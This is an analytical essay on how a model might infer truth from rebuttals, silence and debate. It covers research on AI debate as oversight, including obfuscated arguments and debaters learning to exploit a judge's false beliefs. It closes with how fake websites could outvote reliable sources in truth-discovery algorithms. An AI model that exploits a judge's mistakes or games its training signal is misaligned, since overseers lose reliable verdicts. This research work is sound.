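It is harder to decide whether criticism has failed. The essay's author admits that the verdict on critics of the AI-risk argument is a personal judgement, and several commenters noted that convinced creationists also think their critics have failed. Another commenter argued that if experts' failure to refute an argument counts in its favour, its failure to convince them should count against it. The author accepted this but considered it a small worry in the case of AI risk because there were reasons to doubt that the experts were being rational about it, although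 a believer in almost any doctrine could give the same answer.

### Four test cases

Four claims show what the discount rule does in practice:

- Elephants are larger than mice. This is a truism, and nobody disputes it.
- The Earth is flat. Scientists, teachers and hobbyists have rebutted this many times.
- A village bridge dates from 1874. Suppose a local history website gives this year, the bridge really dates from 1847, and nobody has noticed the mistake.
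- The proportions of the Great Pyramid determine the masses of all subatomic particles. Suppose a self-published book argues this at length, and the few physicists who have seen it consider it beneath reply.

The simplest version of the rule only asks whether anyone has argued against a claim. A better version also asks who won the argument.

| Claim | True? | Rebuttals | Rule that only looks for rebuttals | Rule that also weighs who won |
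|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants are larger than mice | Yes | None | Discounts it | Discounts it |
| The Earth is flat | No | Many | Spares it | Rejects it |
| The bridge dates from 1874 | No | None | Discounts it | Discounts it |
| The pyramid determines particle masses | No | None | Discounts it | Discounts it |

The simple version gets the two best-known claims wrong. It penalises the truism but not the claim that the Earth is flat, because many people have argued against a flat Earth. It is right about the bridge and the pyramid, but it would have treated a correct date for the bridge the same way.

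A model that weighs who won each argument can discount the claim that the Earth is flat, but it would still wrongly discount truisms, which nobody has argued against. The rule also becomes much harder to apply. Flat-Earth writers answer their critics, often at greater length than the critics wrote, so a model that favors whoever replied last would favor the side with more time to reply. To judge the replies on their merits, a model must either understand the subject or have some reliable way to tell a good reply from a bad one.

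### When silence supports a claim

People often treat the absence of reports as evidence that a claim is false. If somebody tells you that an earthquake destroyed Tokyo last week, but you have read the news every day and seen no mention of it, you can be confident that it didn't happen. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg analysed this inference in "If That Were True I Would Have Heard About It by Now" (2011).

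Goldberg argues that believing something didn't happen because you haven't heard about it depends on other people, even though none of them has said anything. The belief is reasonable only if there are sources who would find out about such an event and report it, they have had enough time to do so, and their report would be likely to reach you. The news media meet these conditions for an earthquake in Tokyo, but not for a burst pipe in a Tokyo flat.

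In Goldberg's examples, not having heard about an event is evidence that it didn't happen. We can apply the same reasoning to objections. If there were a serious objection to the claim that elephants are larger than mice, somebody would have raised it by now and I would have heard about it. I have heard none, so there probably isn't one, and the claim is probably true. On this view, a lack of objections supports a claim, provided that people were in a position to object.

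A well-known formal theory of argument also accepts claims that nobody attacks. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced it in 1995 in *On the Acceptability of Arguments*. Dung's framework leaves out the content of arguments and includes only which arguments attack which others. An argument is *acceptable* relative to a set of arguments if members of the set attack all of its attackers, so an argument without attackers is acceptable relative to any set, even the empty one.

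The most cautious way to decide what to accept is to start with the empty set and add every argument that is acceptable relative to it. We then add every argument that is acceptable relative to the enlarged set, and continue until nothing changes. Dung called the result the *grounded extension*. Here is an example with three arguments:

- A: The Earth is flat, because the horizon looks flat.
- B: Photographs from orbit show a globe. (This attacks A.)
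- C: Those photographs are fakes. (This attacks B.)

In the first round, only C enters the set, because it is the only argument without an attacker. In the second round, A enters, because C attacks A's only attacker. B stays out, because nothing in the set attacks C. A third round changes nothing, so the grounded extension contains A and C. The procedure therefore accepts the argument that the Earth is flat.

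Suppose somebody adds argument D, that rival space agencies with no reason to cooperate have published matching photographs. D attacks C, so the first round accepts D, the second accepts B, and A and C are not accepted. The verdict on the shape of the Earth has changed because somebody answered C. The outcome also depends on how we record the dispute. If we leave out D but treat B and C as attacking each other, every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty.

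Dung's theory defines which arguments a reader can defend, given a list of arguments and the attacks between them. Anyone who applied it to the web would have to add the assumption that the list is complete, and would then accept the bridge's wrong date and the pyramid theory along with the truism.

### Weighing silence with Bayes' rule

Each of the two rules can be right in different circumstances, though they seem to contradict each other. By Bayes' rule, the lack of a rebuttal is evidence for a claim if true claims go unrebutted more often than false ones, and evidence against it if they do so less often. We therefore need to know how often each kind goes unrebutted.

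Let *n* be the chance that potential critics notice a claim. Let *t* be the chance that they rebut it if they notice it and it is true, and *f* the chance that they rebut it if they notice it and it is false. The chance that a true claim meets silence is 1 − *nt*, and the chance that a false one does is 1 − *nf*. Silence therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

(1 − *nt*) / (1 − *nf*)

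Suppose critics rebut 80% of the false claims they notice and 10% of the true ones. The first two rows of the table use these rates but differ in how many claims the critics notice. In the third row, critics notice most claims but rarely rebut the false ones.

| Claims noticed | Noticed truths rebutted | Noticed falsehoods rebutted | Silence if true | Silence if false | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
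| 90% | 10% | 80% | 91% | 28% | 3.25 |
| 5% | 10% | 80% | 99.5% | 96% | 1.04 |
| 90% | 10% | 5% | 91% | 95.5% | 0.95 |

In the first row, silence is fairly good evidence for a claim and raises its probability from 50% to 76%. In the second, it is almost worthless as evidence and raises the probability only to 51%. In the third, it is very slight evidence against the claim and lowers the probability to 49%.

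The formula shows when each rule is right. Silence supports a claim when critics are more likely to rebut falsehoods than truths (*f* > *t*), and the share of claims they notice affects only how strong that support is. Silence counts against a claim when *f* < *t*, which may happen with claims that experts find too silly to answer. It counts strongly against a claim only if critics rebut most of the truths they notice and few of the falsehoods, which would be strange.

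Silence can count against a claim in one other way, if critics notice truths more often than falsehoods. So far, this section has assumed that they notice both equally often. If they notice 90% of truths but only 5% of falsehoods, and still rebut 10% of the truths and 80% of the falsehoods they notice, silence multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.91/0.96, or about 0.95. This could happen if false claims mostly appear on websites that few people read. But a model that knows which website a claim comes from can account for the low readership directly, and silence there is then almost no evidence either way.

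Unlike silence, a rebuttal is equally strong evidence whether critics notice 90% of claims or 5%, because *n* cancels out. At the original rates, it multiplies the odds that a claim is false by eight. This isn't conclusive, since people also rebut true claims. A claim that was 99% likely to be true would still be 93% likely after one rebuttal. At the rates in the third row, a rebuttal would double the odds that a claim is true, because critics would mostly answer claims with some merit.

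A denial can similarly make a claim more believable. *Negation Neglect*, by Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), found that models absorbed claims from documents that called them false. In the discussion of the paper, one commenter imagines an unprompted, oddly specific denial that the prime minister had sex in the back room of a new IKEA at 5 pm last Tuesday. Most readers would become more suspicious, because people rarely deny something in such detail unless somebody has alleged it.

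Bayes' rule also settles the four test cases. Almost everyone knows enough to correct a text that calls mice larger than elephants, so the lack of objections to the truism that they are smaller is strong evidence for it. Hardly anyone has checked the date of the bridge, so silence should leave a model as confident in it as the local history website warrants. The pyramid theory is in the third row, so silence barely affects it. A model should reject the theory because it conflicts with much of physics, not because it lacks critics. People have argued against the flat Earth claim, so the question of how to treat silence doesn't arise there.

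### Who was paying attention?

To apply this reasoning, a model would need information about how many people noticed a claim and what they would have done if it were false. Text contains some clues, since a post with fifty comments or a paper with many citations has had readers. The date of a claim matters too, because a post written the day before the training data was collected has had little time to draw replies.

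The essay on failed counter-arguments assumes that effective criticisms, if they existed, would generally appear where a reader could expect to find them. When a commenter asked about this assumption, the author called it reasonable. The commenter replied that whoever controls a discussion can let in only bad criticisms. Somebody could also stage weak opposition so that a claim seems to have survived a test. Even without deception, a claim can lack critics because it is hard to read. Another commenter noted that understanding some of the arguments for AI risk used to require reading hundreds of pages of blog posts, so the lack of good replies might only mean that few outsiders had finished them.

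Critics of a long argument also tend to stop reading before the end. Suppose a thousand people start a five-chapter book defending a doctrine, and each chapter fails to convince 40% of its remaining readers, who then stop reading. Only 78 people finish. Nearly everyone who reads the fifth chapter already accepted the first four, so it will attract few rebuttals even if it is the weakest. A model that counted the book's readers would overestimate how closely potential critics had examined that chapter.

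The model must also have access to the rebuttals that people did write. Some are behind paywalls, in deleted posts or in languages that are rare in the training collection. If only half of all rebuttals reach the collection, the chance of silence in the first row of the table becomes 95.5% for true claims and 64% for false ones. Silence then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by about 1.5 instead of 3.25. A developer who kept articles but removed the comments beneath them would unintentionally weaken this evidence.

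Even when a rebuttal is in the collection, the model has to connect it to the claim. A critic may paraphrase the claim, or answer it years later in another document. Retracted scientific papers are an easier case, because the journal usually puts a notice on the paper itself. Still, *Negation Neglect* reports rough early tests in which models gave a retracted paper's conclusions when asked a relevant question, even though the same models could say that the paper had been retracted when asked about it directly. *Negation Neglect* warns that this evidence isn't clean, since copies of the retracted papers without the notice may also have been in the training text.

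A model can measure how often people rebut claims, but not how often they rebut false ones. Suppose half of the claims in a collection are false, critics notice 90% of all claims, and they rebut 80% of the falsehoods they notice and 10% of the truths. They would then rebut 40.5% of all claims. They would rebut the same share if they instead rebutted 80% of the truths they notice and 10% of the falsehoods. A claim without a rebuttal would be 3.25 times as likely to be true as false in the first case, and the reverse in the second.

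This is the reversed answer key problem again, and the second world has real examples. On a flat-Earth forum, a post that calls the Earth a globe draws immediate objections, while a post about the ice wall at the edge of the disc may draw none. Silence there shows that a claim fits the members' beliefs. A model could treat silence as evidence of truth only if it already knew that the people who object on a given site are usually right.

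### Systems that score viewpoints and arguments

Some current systems for checking claims consider opposing views, but none of those described here simply applies the discount rule. In *TRACE*, Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about one billion parameters to rate the reliability of web articles from 0.1 to 1.0. The training prompt lists factors to consider, including factual accuracy, logical coherence and the "number of alternative viewpoints", but doesn't specify whether more viewpoints should raise or lower the score.

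The model learns from labels how to use these factors. Chandra and colleagues gave each article a base score that combines ratings of its outlet by Media Bias/Fact Check, Ad Fontes Media and NewsGuard. Most of these scores were high, so the researchers also made damaged copies of articles and reduced the copies' scores by a fixed percentage for each kind of damage. For one kind, they replaced words with their opposites, such as "is" with "is not", and cut the score by 60%. If an article from an outlet rated 0.9 said that the Earth is round, a copy saying it is not round would get 0.36.

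Neither step counts viewpoints or rebuttals. The model could learn to use the number of viewpoints only to the extent that highly rated outlets tend to present more or fewer of them than other outlets do. The researchers tested the model on outlets that weren't in its training set, so it couldn't score well just by memorising outlets. But it was still learning to reproduce the judgement of three rating organisations.

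A second system follows Mill's advice to imagine opponents when there are none. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes its own arguments for and against a claim, so the system doesn't depend on anybody having published a rebuttal. For the claim that it is a good idea to drink milk when you have a cough, the model might write that milk is a traditional remedy, and also that no scientific study has confirmed the benefit. The model then scores the strength of each argument from 0 to 1, and a fixed formula combines the scores.

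The formula first combines all the arguments on each side. If the arguments against a claim have strengths *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, their combined strength is

1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)…

and the same goes for the arguments in favour. A side with no arguments has a strength of zero. The claim also has a base score, which is its strength before any arguments. If the two sides are equally strong, the claim keeps its base score. If the supporting side is stronger by an amount *d*, the score moves a fraction *d* of the way toward 1, and if the opposing side is stronger, it moves the same fraction of the way toward 0.

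Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.5, one supporting argument of strength 0.85 and one opposing argument of strength 0.70. The difference is 0.15, so the score rises by 15% of the remaining distance to 1, reaching 0.575. The system would label this claim true because its score is above the 0.5 threshold. With the opposing argument alone, the score would have been 0.15.

Under this formula, a claim with no arguments on either side keeps its base score. This is reasonable when nobody was paying attention, but when many people were, the lack of arguments is useful evidence that the formula ignores. The formula also gives the same score to an undiscussed claim and a claim with equally strong arguments on both sides.

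Because the strengths accumulate, many weak arguments can outweigh a good one. Ten opposing arguments of strength 0.2 have a combined strength of 0.89, which outweighs a single supporting argument of 0.85. This matters less while the model writes a fixed number of arguments for each side. If the formula were applied to arguments from the web, those from one prolific forum could outweigh better ones by number alone, and ten rewordings of one argument would count as ten arguments.

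Freedman and colleagues didn't fine-tune the models for this task, but their work still involved supervision. They used 200 labelled claims from each of two datasets to choose their prompts, and others to grade the results. They also used models that developers had already trained to follow instructions. On claims about common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning and medicine, the method performed about as well as asking the models directly or having them reason step by step. Its main advantage is that a person can see which arguments produced the verdict and change one that looks wrong.

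The similar accuracy is unsurprising because both methods draw on the same model's knowledge. A model that has absorbed a false doctrine may write weak objections to it, or write good ones and score them low. Because one model writes and grades both sides, neither side has an opponent with any reason to expose its mistakes.

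## Can truth be read off from who wins a debate?

In *AI debate*, two models defend opposing answers to a question, and a judge that usually knows less than they do picks the winner. Each model gains by exposing the other's mistakes. If the true answer tends to win, the judge can learn things from the debate that it could not have worked out alone.

### The 2018 proposal

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than the people training them. In the scheme, described in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, two similar copies of a strong model argue about a question, and each tries to convince a judge. Irving compared this to self-play, in which programs get better at chess or Go by playing against themselves. The scheme relies on the hope that a lie is harder to defend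 than to expose, so that honesty is the best way to win.

A weak judge might be enough to settle a debate, as a long sum shows. Suppose a ledger lists 1,024 payments, and one debater gives the true total while the other gives a higher one. The judge can't add up the whole ledger, but can look up one payment and add two numbers. The judge asks both debaters for the totals of the first and second halves. If each debater's halves add up to the total that debater claimed, the two must disagree about at least one half. They split that half in the same way, and keep going. The liar can choose which payment to misstate, but after ten splits in total the debaters disagree about a single payment, and the judge can look it up to see who is lying.

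*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the general result proved in the 2018 proposal. With ideal debaters, a judge with little computing power can decide problems far harder than any it could solve alone. In the paper's example, an argument about a large change to a program narrows to which version of a software library is installed. A person can check that without reading the rest of the code.

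In both examples, the dispute ends with an outside check of the ledger or the installed library. If only another source could answer the final question, the judge would again need to know which sources to trust.

The three researchers also ran a small experiment. Two programs could see a picture of a handwritten digit, say a 5, but the judge could not. One program argued that it was a 5 and the other that it was a 6, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge. After six pixels, the judge named the right digit 89% of the time, compared with 59% when the pixels were chosen at random. The judge was a model that had already learned to recognise digits from labelled images, so it relied on supervision from before the debate. The debaters could also choose only which real pixels to show and could not invent false ones.

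### Hidden stories and verified quotations

Early tests with language models were discouraging. In a 2022 study that Quanta Magazine describes, people who took a difficult multiple-choice test while models argued for different answers did no better than people who took it without the arguments.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported a clearer success. The debaters could read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the judge could not. The judge saw a question about the story and two possible answers, and each debater defended one of them for three rounds, writing at most 150 words per round. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single model that defends one answer, which is right in half of the cases.

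| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed more than half the gap. The best debaters and judges were versions of GPT-4-Turbo, which is now several generations old.

The judge got considerable outside help. A program marked the quotations that matched the story, and the researchers told the judge to trust only those. One of the two answers was always right, and the researchers kept only questions that every earlier reader with enough time had answered correctly. They did choose the human judges without checking who was right, although they could easily have checked. They narrowed 30 judges to 21 by how often the judges agreed with each other and how well they explained their decisions.

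To make a debater more persuasive without using labels, Khan and colleagues had it write up to sixteen versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

The researchers measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which chess players also use. A debater with rating *E*₁ beats one with rating *E*₂ with probability

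1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. Each model got one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. The first was higher, and the gap grew as models became more persuasive overall. On these questions, then, a skilled debater gained more from having the truth on its side than a clumsy one did. The ratings themselves need no labels, but splitting them into right and wrong answers does, and without that split nobody could have known that persuasion was helping.

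Later in 2024, a Google DeepMind team co-led by Zachary Kenton compared debate with consultancy and with asking the judge directly. The tasks included mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, and in some versions the debaters chose their own side. According to denisemester, in *Arguing for the Truth?*, debate generally did better than consultancy, and judges were more accurate when the debaters were stronger. Quanta Magazine goes further and reports that debate always increased accuracy. But in the same article, Kenton said that details such as who had the last word can sway a model, so debate may not beat simple alternatives on some tasks.

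### What a judge does with a critic

Judges appear to use debates less well in experiments with newer models. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a problem, a second criticised it, and a weaker model from the same family decided whether the solution was correct. The critic could also agree with the solution, so the setup was closer to a review than to a contest.

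On logic puzzles, judges were about 11 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro and when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. In consultancy, the Opus judge agreed with every solution. The weakest judge, with 4 billion parameters, showed no clear improvement in mathematics or coding. It tended to summarise the arguments instead of checking them, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when it did check. A judge therefore has to be reasonably competent for debate to help it.

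Even the better judges relied heavily on the critic. One Qwen judge with 35 billion parameters was right in 88% of cases when the critic was right and in 47% when the critic was wrong. Questions that mislead the critic are probably harder, which explains some of the difference. The judge did about as well without the rounds of rebuttal, when it saw only the solution and the critic's first assessment. Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from the critic being better than the judge at spotting errors, and that the judge probably rubber-stamps the critic's view. If so, the judge is trusting an expert, and debate leaves the question of whom to trust unanswered.

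Debate can also mislead when both sides are wrong. In a test on programming problems, Elasky and Nakasako let two GPT-5 debaters each propose a solution. When neither solution worked, the judge gave the right verdict 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after consultancy. After seeing two confident opponents answer each other's objections, the judge apparently concluded that one of them had to be right.

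### COVID-19 and climate claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which people already had opinions. These claims are closer to the disputes that divide real sources than questions about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story, which people don't have strong feelings about.

The COVID-19 study included 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Participants judged claims such as "Pregnant women with coronavirus are at an increased risk of severe illness". Each gave an opinion, spent three rounds with either one AI adviser or two opposing ones, and then judged the claim again. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o that could cite web pages, including misinformation that supported the false answer.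 Participants couldn't open the pages.

Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10% across the COVID-19 and climate claims. On COVID-19, the improvement was up to 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptics. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The two groups were about equally accurate in debates, so these figures don't support the conclusion that sceptics are hard to convince. The mainstream group had more room to improve because it had done somewhat worse than the sceptics in consultancy, and the difference between the groups' gains was not statistically significant. Also, not every claim bore directly on the sceptics' beliefs. One claim was that talking can leave droplets in the air for eight to fourteen minutes, which someone can accept while still distrusting vaccines.

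Selection and practice may also account for part of the overall gain. Rahman and colleagues chose 51 of the 68 participants to judge the debates, partly for their thoughtful engagement and well-argued answers in the consultancy sessions, which had also given them some practice.

AI judges did at least as well as people. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, and 78.5% when the researchers gave it a human participant's profile, including their age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. It is unclear why the profile helped. But every type of AI judge was also more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and those comparisons don't depend on how the researchers selected people.

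The judges didn't need to be told which answer was true, but the researchers had to know in order to collect web pages for each side. They report that reliable pages were easy to find, whereas finding misinformation often took targeted searches of unreliable sites. Giving both sides something to cite was sensible for an experiment, but on many fringe subjects, the open web would have more unreliable pages than reliable ones.

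### Scoring arguments without a judge

If a competent judge is hard to find, perhaps arguments can be scored from their relations to one another. Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues tried this in *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, with an algorithm called ArgRank. Dung's framework records only which arguments attack which, whereas ArgRank uses support between arguments the way PageRank uses links between web pages. An argument scores well if other well-supported arguments support it, and a debater's score depends on the scores of that debater's arguments.

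Bricman then used debates between copies of a language model to train a model called DebateGPT, with ArgRank as the reward. The model wrote most of its own training text, and no person had to judge who had won. Bricman hoped that models would keep improving at reasoning by arguing with themselves, even beyond human ability, but acknowledged that the early results were poor and considered replacing ArgRank with established methods for evaluating arguments.

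Better engineering might fix the results, but a small example shows a deeper problem. Suppose a flat-Earth debater makes two arguments:

- The horizon looks flat, so photographs of a curved Earth must be fakes.
- Photographs of a curved Earth are fakes, so nothing contradicts the flat horizon.

One debater makes two flat-Earth statements that support each other. The opponent says that ships disappear from the bottom up, which supports a second statement, that the sea is curved. PageRank, with its usual setting of passing 85% of each score along the links, gives the flat-Earth pair 82% of the total score and the opponent's pair 18%. The flat-Earth pair scores higher because its statements keep passing score back to each other, while the opponent's chain ends after one step. PageRank uses only these links, so it doesn't take into account that people have seen ships disappear this way.

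The book discusses ArgRank alongside several older ideas of what makes an argument good. One is that an argument succeeds if it persuades its audience, which the book warns can degenerate into sophistry. Another is that an argument succeeds if no opponent could undermine it in an orderly dialogue. This second idea is much closer to truth, but it refers to every possible opponent, and a real debate includes only one. The book therefore proposes measuring how much effort by opponents a position can withstand before it falls. A false position could still withstand a great deal of effort if its opponents don't know where to look for its flaws.

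### Debate compared with a vote

In *multi-agent debate*, several models answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own for a few rounds, and then vote, with no judge to pick a winner. Studies had reported that this makes answers more accurate. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked how much of the improvement comes from the discussion and how much from the vote. They gave questions from seven test sets to five copies of a model, and compared three kinds of debate with a vote on the copies' first answers.

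| Model | One copy alone | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 70% | 72% |

Debate's lower average for Qwen comes mainly from simple arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the debate format that did best overall was right only 76% of the time. On the other six test sets, both were right about 73% of the time. Debate always took more computation, because each model had to read and answer the others.

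Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model of how agents change their minds. Suppose each of five agents starts with three units of belief in the right answer and two in a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. After each round, every agent adds one unit to an answer for each agent that gave that answer, including itself.

On average, three of the five agents answer correctly, which takes the belief in the right answer to (3 + 3)/(5 + 5) = 60%. If all five are right, it rises to 80%, and if only one is right, it falls to 40%. These rises and falls average out, so the expected belief stays at 60% for as long as the debate continues. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*.

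When five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote on their first answers is right 68.3% of the time. One round of discussion lowers this to 66.7%. Each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but seeing the same answers has shifted all five in the same direction, so their errors are no longer independent.

Whether this result counts against debate depends on whether agents weigh the reasons for an answer. The agents in this model only count answers, so a correct proof has the same influence as a wild guess. The 2018 proposal assumed instead that the truth has an advantage in argument. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the martingale result alongside a proof by Hu and colleagues that discussion can beat a majority vote when agents treat each other's answers as evidence about an underlying concept.

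The experiments suggest that small models behaved much like the agents that only count. Their average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round. Choi and colleagues improved it by making every agent that had once given the correct answer stick to it. On formal logic, this raised accuracy from 50% to 68% after five rounds. This method requires the answer key, but steering the agents toward the majority's answer needs no labels, and it brought debate up to about the level of the vote.

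Giving the agents different expert roles, such as doctor and psychologist, helped a little. The best debate reached 84% on medical questions, compared with 82% for a vote. But role-play doesn't give copies of one model different knowledge. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) uses agents from different companies so that their blind spots overlap less, and warns that adding more agents of similar ability may amplify shared biases. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports that debates among identical models often fail to beat a vote when both use the same amount of computing.

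### Persuasion and truth

Critics of AI debate have long worried that a judge will reward the better speaker. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, from ordinary people to debate champions, in 18,978 conversations, and found that the AI systems were more persuasive than the champions. A judge's verdict in an AI debate might therefore reflect little more than which side had the more persuasive model.

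Defenders of debate can answer that persuading someone in a private conversation resembles consultancy, where Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasion leads to worse judgements. In a debate between copies of one model, both sides are equally skilled, so any advantage one side still has may come from arguing for the true answer.

The winner of a debate is a good guide to the truth only if the two sides are well matched. Suppose that defending the truth is worth 100 Elo points. Between equally skilled debaters, the truth then wins 64% of the time. If the liar is 200 points more skilled, the honest debater is 100 points behind overall and wins only 36% of the time. The developers of a debate system can match the two sides by using the same model for both. Nobody matches the sides when a physics teacher debates a professional flat-Earth lecturer, who may be the more skilled debater.

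A debate can also do harm when people read it afterwards. In *Beyond Detection*, Han, Ma and colleagues built a system in which two teams of GPT-4o agents argue about a news claim, using evidence they look up on Wikipedia, and a panel of AI judges evaluates the arguments. The system correctly classified 78% of 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. The researchers then showed people the system's explanations and asked them whether the claims were true.

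| Readers' accuracy | Without help | With the system's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False claims, system right | 63.6% | 80.4% |
| True claims, system right | 67.4% | 81.2% |
| False claims, system wrong | 59.6% | 42.0% |
| True claims, system wrong | 68.8% | 52.0% |

The system's explanation swayed readers about as much when it was wrong as when it was right, so they evidently couldn't tell a good explanation from a bad one. Adding an accurate report by a professional fact-checker didn't fully offset the effect of a wrong explanation. Readers who saw only the fact-checker's report on a false claim were right 81.2% of the time, compared with 68.0% for those who also saw the system's mistaken explanation.

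### Flaws that nobody can find

A debater arguing for the true answer may also lose because it can't find the error in a false argument. Barnes described this as the problem of *obfuscated arguments* in 2020, after it came up in experiments.

Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false claim with an argument of 100 steps, all of which must hold. Exactly one step is false, but each is so hard to check that neither debater knows which. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, and therefore that the argument contains a mistake, but the rules require it to dispute a particular step. It has a 1% chance of choosing the false one. If it chooses any other step, its objection is wrong, and to the judge the debate looks the same as one in which a bad critic attacks a sound argument. The ledger example avoided this problem only because the honest debater knew every entry.

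In 2024, Brown-Cohen and other researchers had proposed a version that removes the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can check. That gives up the main attraction of debate, which was that the judge has to look at only a small part. The *prover-estimator debate* that Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025 keeps it, and changes what the opponent has to do:

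1. The prover breaks its claim into steps.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each step is true, without having to name a mistake.
3. The prover picks one step and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues about that step.

In the example, the estimator can assign every step a probability of 99%. The prover doesn't know where the mistake is either, so it can't find a step whose probability is clearly wrong. But a 1% chance of error in each of 100 steps can add up to a 100% chance that the argument fails, so the prover hasn't established its claim and loses.

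Honest provers can still win if their arguments hold up even when some steps fail. For example, a claim might need only 60 of 100 steps to hold, as when a programmer supports a piece of code with many overlapping tests. If each step has a 1% chance of failing, one step fails on average, and the chance that 41 or more fail is at most 1/41, or about 2.4%, even if failures tend to occur together. The claim is then at least about 97.6% likely to be true, so the estimator's small doubts about each step don't add up to a large doubt about the claim.

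Brown-Cohen and colleagues call arguments of the second kind *stable*, because small changes in the probabilities of the steps don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. They prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can always win, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power. The first version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and they corrected the error in a later revision.

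The drawback is that a true claim loses if every workable argument for it is unstable. Long mathematical proofs may be like this, since one bad step can ruin them. The researchers consider this the safer mistake, and they argue that people should be suspicious anyway of a conclusion that depends precisely on many vague judgements. That seems right for most disputes between sources. The evidence for a round Earth comes from ships, eclipses, time zones and satellites, and would still be convincing if any one of them were discounted, while a typical conspiracy theory fails if any step in its argument is wrong.

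### Judges who share a false belief

None of these protocols can correct the judge's errors about the smallest questions. The theory treats the judge as an *oracle*, meaning that it takes the judge's answers as given, and debate extends those answers to harder problems. If the judge believes that all photographs from space are fakes, a debate about the shape of the Earth may narrow to whether a particular photograph is real, and the judge will then decide for the wrong side.

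Debate can still be useful when the judge starts with a false belief, because good arguments can move the judge toward the truth. Suppose a judge gives a true claim a 10% chance, and the debate supplies evidence four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the judge's confidence rises to about 31%. The judge still picks the wrong side, so training based only on the verdict would reward the debater who argued against the true claim.

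Repeated training could make this worse. Debaters trained on a judge's verdicts will learn to appeal to the judge's false beliefs, even if nobody intends it. Replacing one judge with a panel helps only if the members have different beliefs, and models trained on the same text are likely to share its misconceptions. Choi and colleagues cite earlier work in which debating models converged on the majority's view even when it was a common misconception.

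If a judge consistently favours a false doctrine, its defenders win more often, and making the debaters more persuasive could widen their lead, just as it widened the lead of truthful debaters in the science-fiction experiment. A developer without labels couldn't tell the two cases apart from the debate results alone.

### Arguments that nobody staged

The arguments a model reads in pretraining lack nearly all the conditions that made the debate experiments work. Khan and colleagues gave both sides the same ability and the same number of words, and required both to answer. On a web forum, people choose whether to take part, and those who believe the Earth is flat may care more about its shape than anyone else does. An astronomer can leave when the discussion gets tedious, so the more patient side often gets the last word. Both sides may also be wrong, and some controversies exist only because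 someone staged them for the public.

The finding that rebuttals add little is mildly encouraging. If one competent review gives a judge most of the benefit, a single careful critique of a flat-Earth book could be enough, without a complete exchange. The model would still have to recognise the critique as competent, whereas the judge in the experiments could rely on the critic being a stronger model than itself.

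A developer could instead have models hold new debates about the claims in a collection, with equal sides that must reply to each other. The debaters could quote the collection, and a program could check every quotation, as in the science-fiction experiment. In that experiment, the story determined the right answer, because whatever it said about its characters was true. A collection can include false documents, so a verified quotation from a flat-Earth pamphlet would show only that the pamphlet contains those words.

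## How can consensus and controversy be faked?

Once people know which rule a model uses to infer truth from text, they can write text that satisfies the rule. Suppose a truth discovery algorithm assumes that every new website is independent and right 60% of the time. Each new site that states a claim then multiplies the claim's odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. An established source that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of its answer by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Five fake sites that give the opposite answer multiply its odds by 1.5⁵ = 7.6, and six multiply them by 1.5⁶ = 11.4, so anyone who can set up six websites can outvote the established source.

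Stricter assumptions make faking harder but don't prevent it. If new sites start with a score of 51%, a faker needs 55 of them to outweigh the established source. If they start at 50%, no number is enough, but honest new sites also have no influence until they have built up a record. A faker can build up a record too, by copying hundreds of correct facts from an encyclopedia and lying about a single subject. If that earns a site a score of 99%, it outweighs the established source on its own.

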